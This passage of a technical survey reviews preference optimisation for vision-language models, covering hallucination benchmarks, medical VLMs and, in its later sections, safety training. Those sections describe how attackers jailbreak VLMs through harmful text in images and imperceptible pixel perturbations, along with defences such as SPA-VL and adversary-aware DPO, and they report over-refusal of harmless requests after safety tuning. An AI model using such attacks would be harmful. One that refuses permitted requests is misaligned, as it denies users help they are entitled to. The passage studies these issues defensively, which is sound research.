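|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, 400 million parameters | 50.9 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
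| SigLIP2, 400 million parameters | 52.4 | 54.6 | 55.6 |
| SigLIP2, one billion parameters | 53.9 | 55.4 | 56.7 |

With PIVOT, the smaller SigLIP2 encoder outperformed the original version of the larger one. The extra training took 18 hours on eight GPUs. But supervised fine-tuning also produced more than half of each gain, so training the encoder together with a language model contributed more to the gains than the preference pairs did.

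PIVOT's advantage also shrank when all parameters, including the encoder's, were trainable in the last training stage. It raised the smaller SigLIP2 encoder's score only from 54.5 to 55.2. Song and colleagues report no SFT result for this setting, so it is unknown how much of the 0.7-point gain came from DPO.

### ViPSy: details that survive redrawing

Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, tested DPO on a model with a lower starting level, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and did compare it with the model before training. Their method, ViPSy, builds preference pairs from details that keep reappearing when an image generator redraws a picture from the model's own captions:

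1. The model being trained writes eight captions of an image.
2. An image generator draws a new picture from each caption.
3. A much larger VLM compares each new picture with the original and lists what they share.
4. The larger VLM merges the eight lists into one, called the visual cue.
5. The model being trained describes the original image eight times, with the cue in the prompt.
6. The larger VLM picks the description that fits the original image best as the chosen answer and the one that fits it worst as the rejected answer.

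Suppose the image shows a knife and a plate, and one caption adds a fork. The generator will probably draw the fork, but the original image has none, so the comparison should leave the fork out of the cue. If no caption mentions an object, the method can recover it only by chance.

Standard DPO then trains the model on 7,000 of these pairs without showing it the cue, so the model learns to give, from the image alone, the kind of answer it could previously give with the cue. Nam and Jeong trained adapters in the language model, the projector and the encoder.

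The share of Object HalBench responses with a hallucinated object fell from 51.3% to 4.0%, and the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination fell from 36.8% to 9.6%. Nam and Jeong don't report object coverage, so some of the decrease may come from listing fewer objects, as in Lee's comparisons at equal recall.

That explanation doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, where a model gains nothing by mentioning less. ViPSy raised accuracy from 33.4% to 35.4% on MMStar, from 23.3% to 30.6% on MMVP and from 61.9% to 64.4% on CV-Bench. MMVP has only 150 image pairs, so the gain there amounts to 11 more pairs answered correctly. When Nam and Jeong sampled the answers with some randomness and averaged five runs, the gain on MMVP was 2.8 points instead of 7.3.

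The encoder also improved slightly. With eight labelled images per category, a linear classifier on its features reached 60.0% on ImageNet, up from 59.3% before training. On COCO, the share of correctly labelled patches rose from 34.7% to 35.9%. The third test was to classify sentences shown as images as positive or negative, and accuracy was close to chance (50%) both before and after training. Nam and Jeong did not compare ViPSy with SFT, so the encoder might have gained as much from other training on the same images.

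The visual cue reduced hallucination more than it improved perception. When Nam and Jeong left it out and had the larger VLM choose between ordinary descriptions, the average score on MMStar, MMVP and CV-Bench still rose from 39.5% to 42.5%, compared with 43.5% for the full method. Most of the improvement in perception therefore came from standard DPO on the model's own answers, with a strong judge. The cue did halve the share of AMBER descriptions containing a hallucination, from 19.7% to 9.6%.

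### Fewer hallucinations without better perception

Nam and Jeong ran the same tests on models that other groups had trained from LLaVA-1.5-7B. All figures are percentages:

| Method | Object HalBench responses with a hallucination | MMStar | MMVP | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 51.3 | 33.4 | 23.3 | 61.9 |
| HA-DPO | 39.0 | 32.7 | 22.6 | 61.4 |
| POVID | 31.6 | 33.6 | 25.3 | 62.6 |
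| RLAIF-V | 8.6 | 34.0 | 24.0 | 42.4 |
| OPA-DPO | 8.6 | 32.8 | 28.0 | 59.5 |
| ViPSy without the cue | 7.6 | 34.3 | 28.6 | 64.6 |
| ViPSy | 4.0 | 35.4 | 30.6 | 64.4 |

Lower hallucination rates did not reliably come with better perception. RLAIF-V and OPA-DPO hallucinated equally often in descriptions, but their CV-Bench scores were 17 points apart. RLAIF-V's drop on CV-Bench is surprising because it kept the largest advantage at equal recall. Perhaps training on descriptions made the model worse at answering in CV-Bench's multiple-choice format, which would lower its score even if its perception were unchanged.

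Feng and colleagues got mixed results with PEA-DPO, their method that adds damaged images to DPO. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score rose from 30.3 to 32.8 on MMStar and from 49.1 to 51.9 on AI2D, a test on science diagrams. On MMMU, a university-level test covering many subjects, its score fell from 32.1 to 30.8 on one set of questions and from 35.3 to 33.4 on another.

*VaPR* also reports little or no improvement on MMMU. Training on its preference pairs, whose two answers are similar in length and style, improved the 3B version of Qwen2.5-VL by 2% and the 7B version by 1%, mostly on vision-centric tests. In these studies, as in Song and colleagues' experiments, preference training improved perception more than knowledge. *Reasoning Matters* (2026), which applies preference training to a model that writes out its reasoning, reports higher accuracy on MMVP than the untrained model and the other methods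 it tested.

### Asking the same question about two images

The most direct way to check whether a model uses the image is to change the image and keep the question. NaturalBench does this with groups of two images and two questions, where each question has a different answer for each image. A model that ignores the images answers a question the same way both times, so at least one answer is wrong. The strictest score counts a group only if all four answers are right, which guessing would achieve about 6% of the time.

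On this score, Song and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 25.1% after DPO and 16.5% after SFT, while the 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 17.8% and 12.8%. But the larger model's F1 score on POPE was almost the same, at 86.6 after DPO and 86.5 after SFT. *VaPR* also lists NaturalBench among the tests where DPO helped most.

This is the best evidence that preference training can make answers depend more on the image, since a preference for certain wording can't raise the NaturalBench score by itself. The tuned model still gets at least one answer wrong in three quarters of the groups. Song and colleagues again compare DPO with SFT, so their result doesn't show how much DPO improved on the starting model.

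Locating objects is less well tested. The patch-labelling experiments show that the encoder's features contain slightly better information about position. But neither Song and colleagues nor Nam and Jeong asked the tuned VLM to mark an object in the image, so it is unclear whether the model can use that information in its answers.

### What attention maps can show

Zhou and colleagues offered an earlier kind of evidence for POVID by plotting attention weights, which determine how much a language model draws on each earlier part of the input when it writes a token. They plotted these weights for one caption and one answer to a question. The original LLaVA-1.5 put most of its attention on the text, while the POVID model put more on the image. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the training had redirected the model towards the image.

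Two examples can't establish a general change, particularly when the researchers choose them. Attention weight is also a flawed measure of how much a model uses an image. An attention layer multiplies each input vector by a weight and adds up the results. If the vector for an image patch contains little information about the object, a higher weight adds little. Later layers may also not use an earlier layer's output.

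P²-DPO targets this problem. Zhang and colleagues evaluated it with a measure they call Attention Region Fidelity and with degraded images, and report improvements on both. Tests that alter the image are more informative than attention weights because they show whether the answer changes. Lee tested RLAIF-V this way, with the wrong image in the prompt.

### When text and image contradict each other

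DPO can also make a model rely less on images. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B two passages, one as ordinary text and one as a picture of text, that supported different answers to a question. Both contradicted what the model had learned in training.

Before DPO, the model mostly followed whichever passage came second. The researchers then trained it on 1,834 preference pairs, each with a picture of a misleading passage. The chosen answer was the true one, and the rejected answer was the one in the picture.

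They measured the balance between the two sources with a score from −100, where the model only ever follows the text, to 100, where it only ever follows the picture. The last two columns convert this into the picture's share of the answers that followed either passage:

| Order | Score before DPO | Score after DPO | Picture's share before | Picture's share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture first | −68.9 | −88.1 | 15.6% | 6.0% |
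| Text first | 68.5 | 65.6 | 84.2% | 82.8% |

DPO made the model rely slightly less on the picture when the text came first. When the picture came first, the model already favoured the text, and DPO strengthened that preference considerably. The model still mostly followed whichever input came second, so training shifted it towards text without making it more consistent.

This is roughly what the training rewarded, because in every pair the image was wrong and the chosen answer contradicted it. The experiment shows that DPO can teach a model to rely less on a kind of input, even in a situation missing from the training data, since none of the pairs included a competing text passage. It doesn't show that DPO against hallucination has the same effect, because in that training the chosen answer is supposed to agree with the image.

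The pictures also contained only text, so the test measured which source the model follows and has little bearing on how well it recognises objects. In the same study, SFT produced a better balance, reducing the text-first score from 73.8 to 52.0 and leaving the other score almost unchanged. But the SFT training data also included examples in which an image and its description disagreed, so we can't tell from Lee and colleagues' results which method is better. A more direct test for hallucination would pair photographs with misleading text and reward answers that match the photograph.

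## Do the results hold for newer models and for medicine?

Most of the results so far come from LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, and concern objects in everyday photographs. Developers of newer open models also use preference optimisation, but mainly to improve reasoning. In medicine, a comparison of nine versions of DPO found no consistent advantage over supervised fine-tuning.

### Mixed preference optimisation

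In 2024, many open VLMs answered less accurately when they wrote out their reasoning first. On MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, InternVL2-8B scored 58.3 when it answered directly and 56.8 when it reasoned step by step. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, attribute this to SFT, which trains a model only to continue correct text. When the model then has to continue its own text, it builds on its earlier mistakes, and more of them can accumulate the longer it reasons.

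Their method, mixed preference optimisation (MPO), trains on preference pairs with three losses at once:

loss = 0.8 · preference loss + 0.2 · quality loss + 1 · generation loss

preference loss = the DPO loss

quality loss = −log σ( r_w − δ ) − log σ( δ − r_l )

generation loss = −log π(y_w | x) / (number of tokens in y_w)

Here r_w and r_l are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, without the partition function, and δ is a running average of past rewards. While DPO only compares the two answers, the quality loss rates each one separately, pushing the chosen answer's reward above the average and the rejected answer's below it. The generation loss is SFT on the chosen answer, which keeps that answer from becoming less probable, much like the anchor in mDPO.

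DPO alone raised accuracy but left the model prone to breaking down in long answers. Of its responses, 16.4% were gibberish or repetition with no usable final answer, compared with 0.3% after MPO. On M3CoT, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, accuracy with written reasoning was 72.7% after DPO, 78.5% with the quality loss added, 78.9% with the generation loss added and 79.1% with both. Either loss alone therefore gave most of the accuracy gain from adding both.

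InternVL2 models wrote the answers in the training set, MMPR, which has about three million pairs. About 2.5 million of these concern questions with a known answer. The model writes up to 32 solutions to each of these questions, and a chosen solution that reaches the known answer is paired with a rejected one whose final answer is wrong or unclear. Nobody checks the reasoning, so a lucky guess can count as a good solution.

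The other 750,000 or so pairs mostly come from open-ended questions. The model's ordinary answer is the chosen response. To produce the rejected response, the model keeps the first half of that answer and rewrites the rest without the image, which tends to add hallucinations. This technique, DropoutNTP, resembles Apple's BDHS but removes the image completely.

MPO improved both sizes of InternVL2 on every benchmark:

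| Model | M3CoT | MathVista | MMMU | MM-Vet | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 59.3 | 58.3 | 51.2 | 54.2 | 3.3 |
| InternVL2-8B with MPO | 79.2 | 67.0 | 54.0 | 56.2 | 3.5 |
| InternVL2-76B | 65.4 | 67.5 | 58.3 | 65.7 | 3.8 |
| InternVL2-76B with MPO | 82.0 | 70.9 | 64.4 | 69.5 | 4.2 |

The large gain on M3CoT partly reflects practice, since MMPR includes questions from the same dataset.

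Wang, Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the smaller model on the chosen answers alone (SFT). When the model wrote out its reasoning, SFT raised its MathVista score from 56.8 to 64.2, nearly three quarters of the gain from MPO, which raised it to 67.0. Preference training mattered more on POPE, where the score with written reasoning was 82.9 before training, 84.0 after SFT and 88.1 after MPO. When the model answered directly, its POPE score hardly changed.

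### Preference optimisation in released models

Several developers of open models have added a preference stage after SFT. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes one pass of DPO on pairs with and without images. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *InternVL3*, used MPO on about 300,000 samples. The *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists 580,000 samples for MPO, including 30,000 that people ranked, in a stage that targets answers without extended reasoning. The VLM in *RiverONE* (2026), which specialises in calibration tasks, was also trained with SFT followed by MPO.

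The Qwen team froze the vision encoder in both stages, so DPO can't have improved it the way Song and colleagues observed. Freezing the encoder may reduce accuracy only slightly. In *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026), freezing Qwen2.5-VL-7B's encoder in all three training stages, instead of only one, lowered average accuracy by 0.8 points.

Zhu and colleagues tested seven sizes of InternVL3 with and without the MPO stage. MPO raised the average score on reasoning benchmarks by 0.5 to 4.5 points.

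For the next version, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *InternVL3.5*, followed MPO with online reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from new answers that it writes during training. Like GRPO, their algorithm, GSPO, scores answers to the same question relative to one another:

advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight answers are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them. This is probably why the team favoured questions that models had previously answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time.

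They compared the two stages on the eight-billion-parameter model, averaging seven reasoning benchmarks:

| Training after SFT | GPU hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.6 |
| MPO | 300 | 56.3 |
| GSPO, one pass | 5,500 | 57.3 |
| GSPO, two passes | 11,000 | 58.2 |
| MPO, then GSPO | 5,800 | 60.3 |

MPO achieved nearly three quarters of the gain from one pass of GSPO in about a twentieth of the time. MPO's 300 hours probably exclude the time spent writing the answers, because the team reused an existing dataset. Using both methods worked better than two passes of GSPO and took about half as long.

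The pattern was similar at the other sizes, from one billion to 241 billion parameters. MPO added 1.7 to 3.7 points, and GSPO, the online stage, then added another 2.9 to 9.6. GSPO added more than MPO at seven of the eight sizes. So in InternVL3.5, online reinforcement learning has become the larger source of improvement, but it has not replaced preference optimisation.

These ablations measure reasoning, mostly in mathematics, so they can't show whether either stage reduces hallucination. A model family can improve at reasoning without hallucinating less. The largest InternVL3.5 model averages 66.9 on the reasoning benchmarks, compared with 54.6 for the largest InternVL3 model, but it scores slightly lower on HallusionBench (57.3, compared with 59.1).

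A study from Meta, *Reducing Hallucination in Vision-Language Models via Stage-wise Preference Optimization under Distribution Shift* (Xu, 2026), did target hallucination in a large model, a VLM built on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The study applied SFT on basic visual tasks, then DPO on 50,000 to 120,000 harder examples. Some of these contain a false premise, such as a question about a car in a garage that has no car, and pair a chosen answer that questions the premise with a rejected one that accepts it.

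On about 839 test cases, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer in 32.9% and the baseline's in 24.7%. Two other AI judges also chose the trained model's answer more often, by 7.2 and 6.2 percentage points. Xu reports no hallucination rate and no comparison with single-stage DPO, so these results don't show that the trained model hallucinates less or that training in stages helped.

### Nine versions of DPO on medical images

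In medicine, a VLM has to recognise the type of scan, the organ and the side of the body, which tests of everyday objects don't cover. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models*, studied two medical VLMs, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision, each with a seven-billion-parameter language model. They took 10,000 examples from each model's original training data and used them both for SFT and to build preference pairs for nine versions of DPO:

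- In Text-Hallu, GPT-4o adds errors to the reference answer, as in POVID.
- In Text-Noise, the model writes the rejected answer from a noisy image.
- Two further versions add an SFT loss to Text-Hallu and Text-Noise.
- In IRPO, the model writes 20 answers. The one closest in wording to the reference becomes the chosen answer, and the one furthest from it the rejected answer.
- Image-Noise and Image-ROI keep the answer fixed and add noise to the whole image or to its medically important region.
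- mDPO and MMedPO contrast both answers and images. MMedPO, designed for medicine, combines errors from GPT-4o with noise in the important region.

The tests covered questions about radiology and pathology images, captions for 164 clinical images and reports on 1,031 chest X-rays. For captions and reports, a language model compared the VLM's text with each statement in a reference text. Completeness is the share of reference statements that the VLM's text supports, and contradiction is the share that it contradicts. All figures in the table are percentages:

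| Training | LLaVA-Med, questions correct | HuatuoGPT-Vision, questions correct | LLaVA-Med, caption contradiction | LLaVA-Med, report completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 49.1 | 19.6 | 15.8 |
| SFT | 41.0 | 51.9 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Text-Hallu | 41.3 | 53.2 | 13.9 | 11.0 |
| Text-Hallu with SFT loss | 42.0 | 51.7 | 19.2 | 13.1 |
| Text-Noise | 39.0 | 51.1 | 11.6 | 17.7 |
| Text-Noise with SFT loss | 40.6 | 52.4 | 21.2 | 13.1 |
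| IRPO | 39.0 | 52.7 | 19.8 | 18.3 |
| Image-Noise | 40.0 | 49.6 | 9.4 | 12.2 |
| Image-ROI | 41.0 | 52.4 | 11.4 | 11.3 |
| mDPO | 41.9 | 50.9 | 20.6 | 12.8 |
| MMedPO | 40.1 | 51.8 | 12.8 | 10.8 |

All nine versions answered more questions correctly than the untrained model, but SFT gave a similar improvement. Three versions beat SFT on LLaVA-Med and four on HuatuoGPT-Vision. Only Text-Hallu beat SFT on both, by 0.3 and 1.3 points.

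Results for longer texts were inconsistent. Image-Noise halved contradictions in LLaVA-Med's captions but also reduced completeness from 9.1% to 8.2%. Text-Hallu improved both measures for captions but reduced completeness by almost five points on X-ray reports. Kim and colleagues note that many of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

Two experts also rated how badly four versions of LLaVA-Med misread 40 captioned images and 40 X-rays. A severe error is one that could seriously mislead a diagnosis:

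| Training | Captions, severe errors (%) | Captions, minor errors only (%) | Reports, severe errors (%) | Reports, minor errors only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5 | 7.5 | 82.5 | 15.0 |
| SFT | 85.0 | 15.0 | 77.5 | 17.5 |
| Text-Hallu | 50.0 | 30.0 | 57.5 | 35.0 |
| MMedPO | 67.5 | 17.5 | 60.0 | 35.0 |

DPO has a clearer advantage over SFT here than in the automatic tests. With Text-Hallu, 20 of the 40 captions contained a severe error, compared with 34 after SFT. But only eight of the Text-Hallu captions were free of visual errors, which is far too few for clinical use.

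The experts found four recurring mistakes: confusing one type of image with another, mixing up left and right, naming the wrong body part, and being too vague about location. Vague locations, such as "right lung" for "right lower lobe", became more common in X-ray reports after training, rising from nine reports with the untrained model to 22 after training with Text-Hallu and 24 after SFT.

Kim and colleagues then built preference pairs around these four mistakes. They searched the training examples for relevant keywords and had GPT-4o replace them with plausible errors, such as "left" for "right", while keeping the length and tone the same. They also retrieved a rejected image that differed in the same respect. LLaVA-Med's accuracy on medical questions rose to 45.4–45.6%, against 42.0% for the best of the nine earlier versions. On questions about position and side, accuracy was about 36%,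 up from 26.6% before training and 30.2% after SFT.

The three objectives tried on these pairs (standard DPO, an image comparison and mDPO) scored within 0.2 points of one another, so the choice of loss hardly mattered. The targeted examples seemed to matter, but without an SFT run on the same examples, it is unclear how much the rejected answers contributed. The experts did not rate the new models, and the tests covered only questions, so it is unknown whether captions and reports also improved.

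### Which findings carry over to newer models?

Preference optimisation also reduces hallucinated objects in newer models. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained InternVL2-8B on RLAIF-V's prompts and chosen answers, varying only the method for making rejected answers. Before training, 18.4% of its Object HalBench responses contained a hallucinated object. The rate fell to 10.5% with POVID's method, 7.3% with RLAIF-V's and 7.6% with DropoutNTP, which used 42% fewer tokens per pair than RLAIF-V's. RLAIF-V's method also outperformed POVID's on the older LLaVA-1.5.

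Newer models have less room to improve on this test than LLaVA-1.5-7B, which starts with a rate above 50%. C²-DPO still greatly lowered the rate for Qwen2-VL-2B.

Older preference data may not help newer models. In the P²-DPO experiments, the human-corrected pairs from RLHF-V did not reduce Qwen2.5-VL-7B's hallucination rate on AMBER, but pairs built from the model's own answers did. This fits the argument for on-policy data, although the two sets of pairs also differed in other ways.

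It is less clear whether newer models also achieve lower rates partly by mentioning fewer objects. Lee's comparison at equal recall covered only versions of LLaVA-1.5, and the InternVL2 experiments don't report object coverage. The evidence that DPO can work as well without images comes from only one three-billion-parameter model. Reward models built on the newer InternVL2-8B relied heavily on wording, but researchers have yet to show how much a current VLM does so when trained directly with DPO.

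## Does preference optimisation make multimodal models safer?

Preference pairs can also teach a VLM to refuse harmful requests. The chosen answer declines or offers safe advice, and the rejected answer complies. Training on such pairs sharply reduces harmful answers on standard tests, but the tuned models also refuse some harmless requests. Training against hallucination instead uses pairs whose answers differ in accuracy, and it did not reliably make models safer in the tests described below.

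### Why refusals learned from text may not carry over

The language model inside a VLM has often learned to refuse harmful requests in text. One reason the VLM may still comply is that the request can be in the image, for example as written words. The language model then receives it as vectors from the projector, a form its refusal training did not include.

An image and a text prompt can be harmful together even when neither is harmful alone. "How do I make one of these?" is harmless with a picture of a cake and dangerous with a picture of a bomb. The model has to understand the image before it can tell whether to refuse.

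Images also give attackers more ways to jailbreak a model, that is, to make it give an answer it would normally refuse. *Adversary-Aware DPO* (Weng, Lou and colleagues, 2025) describes two. Some attackers put harmful text or a generated picture into the image. Others, who have access to the model's weights, calculate pixel changes that are too small for a person to notice but make a harmful answer more probable.

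Ji, Chen and colleagues note in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) that teaching a language model to handle images can also erase refusals it had already learned. They asked two VLMs the harmful questions in BeaverTails-V, their own dataset, with and without the images. Adding the images raised the share of unsafe answers from 34.9% to 56.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 3.6% to 27.6% for Qwen2-VL-7B. Part of the rise may come from questions that are harmful only with their image, so these figures don't show how much an image weakens refusal of the same request.

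### SPA-VL: preference pairs about harmful requests

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SPA-VL*, built a large safety dataset for VLMs without human annotators, in four steps:

1. They searched LAION-5B, a public collection of web images with captions, for pictures related to 53 kinds of harm, using six search terms for each.
2. Google's Gemini models wrote three prompts for each image that might draw out a harmful answer: an easy question, a harder question and a statement.
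3. Twelve models answered the prompts. One was a jailbroken version of Gemini, which supplied especially harmful answers.
4. GPT-4V compared two answers from models with different safety records. It chose the less harmful one, or the more helpful one if they were equally harmless. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed, and the researchers kept only consistent choices.

The training set has 93,258 prompts about 31,894 images. In a sample, people agreed with 94 to 98% of GPT-4V's choices. An automatic classifier rated 11.7% of the chosen answers and 42.2% of the rejected ones as unsafe. The rejected answer was therefore rated safe in more than half of the pairs, and these pairs probably train the model to be helpful more than to be harmless.

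Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on this data with DPO and, separately, with PPO, keeping the vision encoder frozen. They tested the trained models on three sets of harmful requests. MM-SafetyBench presents requests as text, images or both. AdvBench contains only text, and its harder version adds an instruction meant to force the model to agree. HarmEval has 265 questions built the same way as the training data.

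A fourth test, HelpEval, measures helpfulness. GPT-4V compares the model's answer with its own and picks the more helpful one, counting only cases where both are safe. In the table, the first three result columns give the percentage of harmful answers, and the last gives the percentage of HelpEval comparisons that the trained model won:

| Training | Pairs | MM-SafetyBench | AdvBench, harder version | HarmEval | HelpEval wins |
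|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.5 | 99.8 | 44.2 | – |
| DPO | 1,000 | 18.8 | 96.7 | 26.0 | 35.7 |
| DPO | 10,000 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 0.4 | 40.9 |
| DPO | 30,000 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 45.7 |
| DPO | 90,000 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 50.6 |
| PPO | 1,000 | 18.8 | 98.5 | 41.9 | 28.6 |
| PPO | 10,000 | 4.3 | 17.5 | 0.0 | 67.6 |
| PPO | 30,000 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 52.1 |
| PPO | 90,000 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 71.0 |

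Both methods almost eliminated harmful answers on these tests. Most of the improvement came with the first 10,000 pairs, and going from 30,000 to 90,000 mainly made the answers more helpful. PPO was usually more helpful than DPO. In the published examples, the DPO model tends to give a short refusal, while the PPO model adds a list of safe alternatives.

The variety of the answers mattered too. After DPO with about 10,000 pairs drawn only from the three safest models, 65.4% of answers on the harder version of AdvBench were harmful. The rate was 60.8% with pairs from the five least safe models and 6.5% with pairs from all 12, so the model seems to need both good and bad examples.

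Even without images, LLaVA-1.5 often complied with harmful requests before preference optimisation, including 98.1% of the ordinary, text-only requests in AdvBench. On MM-SafetyBench, Zhang and colleagues found that it gave harmful answers to 34.5% of the text-only requests but to only 7.7 to 22.6% of the versions with images. Ji and colleagues found the opposite pattern on the same benchmark, with 4.1% for text alone and 23.3% with images. This is probably because they removed the images from requests that depended on them, while Zhang and colleagues used a text-only version that states the whole request.

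It is therefore unclear how much a model learns about harmful images from SPA-VL. If the question alone usually reveals the harm, a model can learn an unconditional preference for refusing. Ji and colleagues argue that SPA-VL's images add little, since the images raised Qwen2-VL-7B's rate of unsafe answers only from 4.0% to 10.8%. But the images raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate from 21.3% to 40.1%, nearly as large an increase as on BeaverTails-V.

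An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the model learned something about images. When they trained the projector along with the language model, harmful answers to MM-SafetyBench images that combine a picture with text fell from 5.4% to 1.2%. Training the projector made almost no difference on AdvBench, which has no images.

### The cost in helpfulness and accuracy

Safety training can make a model over-refuse, meaning that it declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, even when its HelpEval score rises. One HelpEval item pairs a picture of a dog beside a sign about stolen pretzels with the question of what should be done to the dog. The model trained with DPO on 30,000 pairs first said that it could not give advice on this, then recommended a vet.

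The same model also did worse on several tests of image understanding. Its F1 score on POPE fell from 85.9 to 78.6, and its accuracy fell from 62.0% to 58.0% on GQA and from 46.1% to 43.1% on TextVQA. Accuracy on VizWiz, which uses photographs taken by blind people, rose from 54.0% to 57.0%. PPO reduced performance less, with a POPE score of 82.8 for the same amount of data. Some of the fall on POPE may come from the model answering "yes" less often, as in Lee's tests.

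### Separate signals for helpfulness and safety

A SPA-VL pair records a single choice, although the safer answer is not always the more helpful one. *Safe RLHF* (2023) introduced an alternative for text models, which Ji and colleagues adapted to VLMs. It trains one model to score helpfulness, the reward R, and another to score harm, the cost C. The VLM then has to solve

maximise the average of R(x, y), subject to the average of C(x, y) ≤ b

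where b is the highest average cost allowed. A standard way to handle such a limit is to turn it into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier. Training rewards each answer with R − λC and updates the weight as it goes:

λ ← λ + α · (average C − b), kept between 0 and an upper limit

Here α is the step size. If the answers are too harmful on average, λ rises and the penalty on harm increases. Once they are safe enough, λ falls and helpfulness gets more weight again.

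In an invented example, someone asks for help with a fraud:

| Answer | R | C | R − λC with λ = 0 | R − λC with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| A bare refusal | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| A refusal with advice on legal options | 2 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The harmful answer ranks first without the penalty and last when λ is 1. The bare refusal never ranks first, because another safe answer is more helpful.

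To train the two scoring models, Ji and colleagues collected separate judgements of helpfulness and safety for pairs of answers in BeaverTails-V. Safety was harder to learn than helpfulness. With 5,000 pairs, the reward model agreed with 82.2% of the judgements and the cost model with only 54.5%, little better than guessing. With 30,000 pairs, agreement rose to 86.3% and 80.4%. Training could also collapse without the upper limit on λ.

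GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with those of the original models on five benchmarks. A win rate of 0.5 means no change. Safe RLHF-V gave LLaVA-1.5-7B average win rates of 0.68 for safety and 0.75 for helpfulness, with both rates above 0.5 on every benchmark. The paper's reported gains of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness appear to be relative changes in such win rates, so the safety figure doesn't mean that harmful answers fell by a third.

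Training for only one goal gave less balanced results. On BeaverTails-V, DPO with only the helpfulness judgements lowered LLaVA's safety win rate to 0.24, while DPO with only the safety judgements raised it to 0.79. Safe RLHF-V reached 0.58, a much smaller gain in safety than safety-only DPO, but its answers were more helpful.

Safe RLHF trains a model to keep harm within a limit, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that it offers no formal guarantee that the finished model will do so. The paper develops a version for text models with a probabilistic guarantee. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) presents a newer approach for language models, which balances reward against cost during generation without changing the model's weights.

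*MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead mixes safety examples into general preference training. More than 50 annotators scored answers to about 30,000 prompts separately for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethical concerns, then ranked the answers overall. This produced over 120,000 preference pairs. Only 1,999 of the prompts, about 7%, concern safety.

Training used DPO and gave more weight to pairs of responses whose reward-model scores were far apart. DA-DPO does almost the reverse and limits the influence of easy pairs. LLaVA-OneVision-7B improved by 60% on safety and 19.5% on conversation. A small share of safety prompts may therefore be enough to improve safety, although training covered some of the same kinds of request as the tests.

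The preference judgements affect safety more than the algorithm does. When Ji and colleagues applied the MM-RLHF method to LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model's safety win rate on SPA-VL was 0.44 with helpfulness judgements and 0.70 with safety judgements.

### Training against manipulated images

Ordinary safety training leaves a model more exposed to attackers who can calculate harmful changes to the pixels. Weng and colleagues therefore add such changes during training. Their method, adversary-aware DPO (ADPO), first looks for the small change to the image v that makes the harmful answer y_l most probable:

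δ* = the δ, within a set limit, with the highest log π(y_l | v + δ, q)

It then trains the model to prefer the safe answer y_w despite the change:

loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w | v + δ*, q) / π_ref(y_w | v, q) ) − β log( π(y_l | v + δ*, q) / π_ref(y_l | v, q) ) )

The model being trained receives the manipulated image, and the reference model receives the clean one. Since this is true for both answers, the partition function still cancels.

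Before DPO, supervised training teaches the reference model to give safe answers to manipulated images and normal answers to ordinary questions. The whole method used only 200 harmful examples and 500 ordinary ones.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded on LLaVA-1.5-7B, in per cent, with two general benchmarks on the right. The first attack calculates a new image for each request, and the second uses one image for all of them. The third puts the harmful content into ordinary-looking pictures or text in the image, and the fourth combines a text jailbreak with a related picture:

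| Training | Pixels, one image per request | Pixels, one image for all | Harmful content in the image | Text jailbreak with a picture | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 64.5 | 55.1 | 42.0 | 29.9 | 59.5 |
| SFT | 76.0 | 19.0 | 10.3 | 27.1 | 28.6 | 53.6 |
| DPO | 33.0 | 12.0 | 8.8 | 9.6 | 28.9 | 54.4 |
| DPO with the special reference model | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 23.3 | 47.7 |
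| ADPO | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 24.2 | 48.2 |

Models trained with standard DPO resisted all four attacks better than those trained with SFT, most clearly the first. The comparison favours DPO, though, because it made ten passes through the data and SFT made two. ADPO stopped nearly all the attacks, but standard DPO did about as well when it started from the reference model that had been trained on manipulated images. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from that supervised training.

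The protection substantially reduced performance on ordinary tasks. The score on LLaVA-Bench fell by 11 points, and the newer LLaVA-1.6-7B read text in images less accurately, with its OCRBench score falling from 500 to 433. Weng and colleagues suggest that the model became too cautious with harmless questions. They used only one method of calculating pixel changes during training, so other attacks may work better.

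### Refusals that depend on wording

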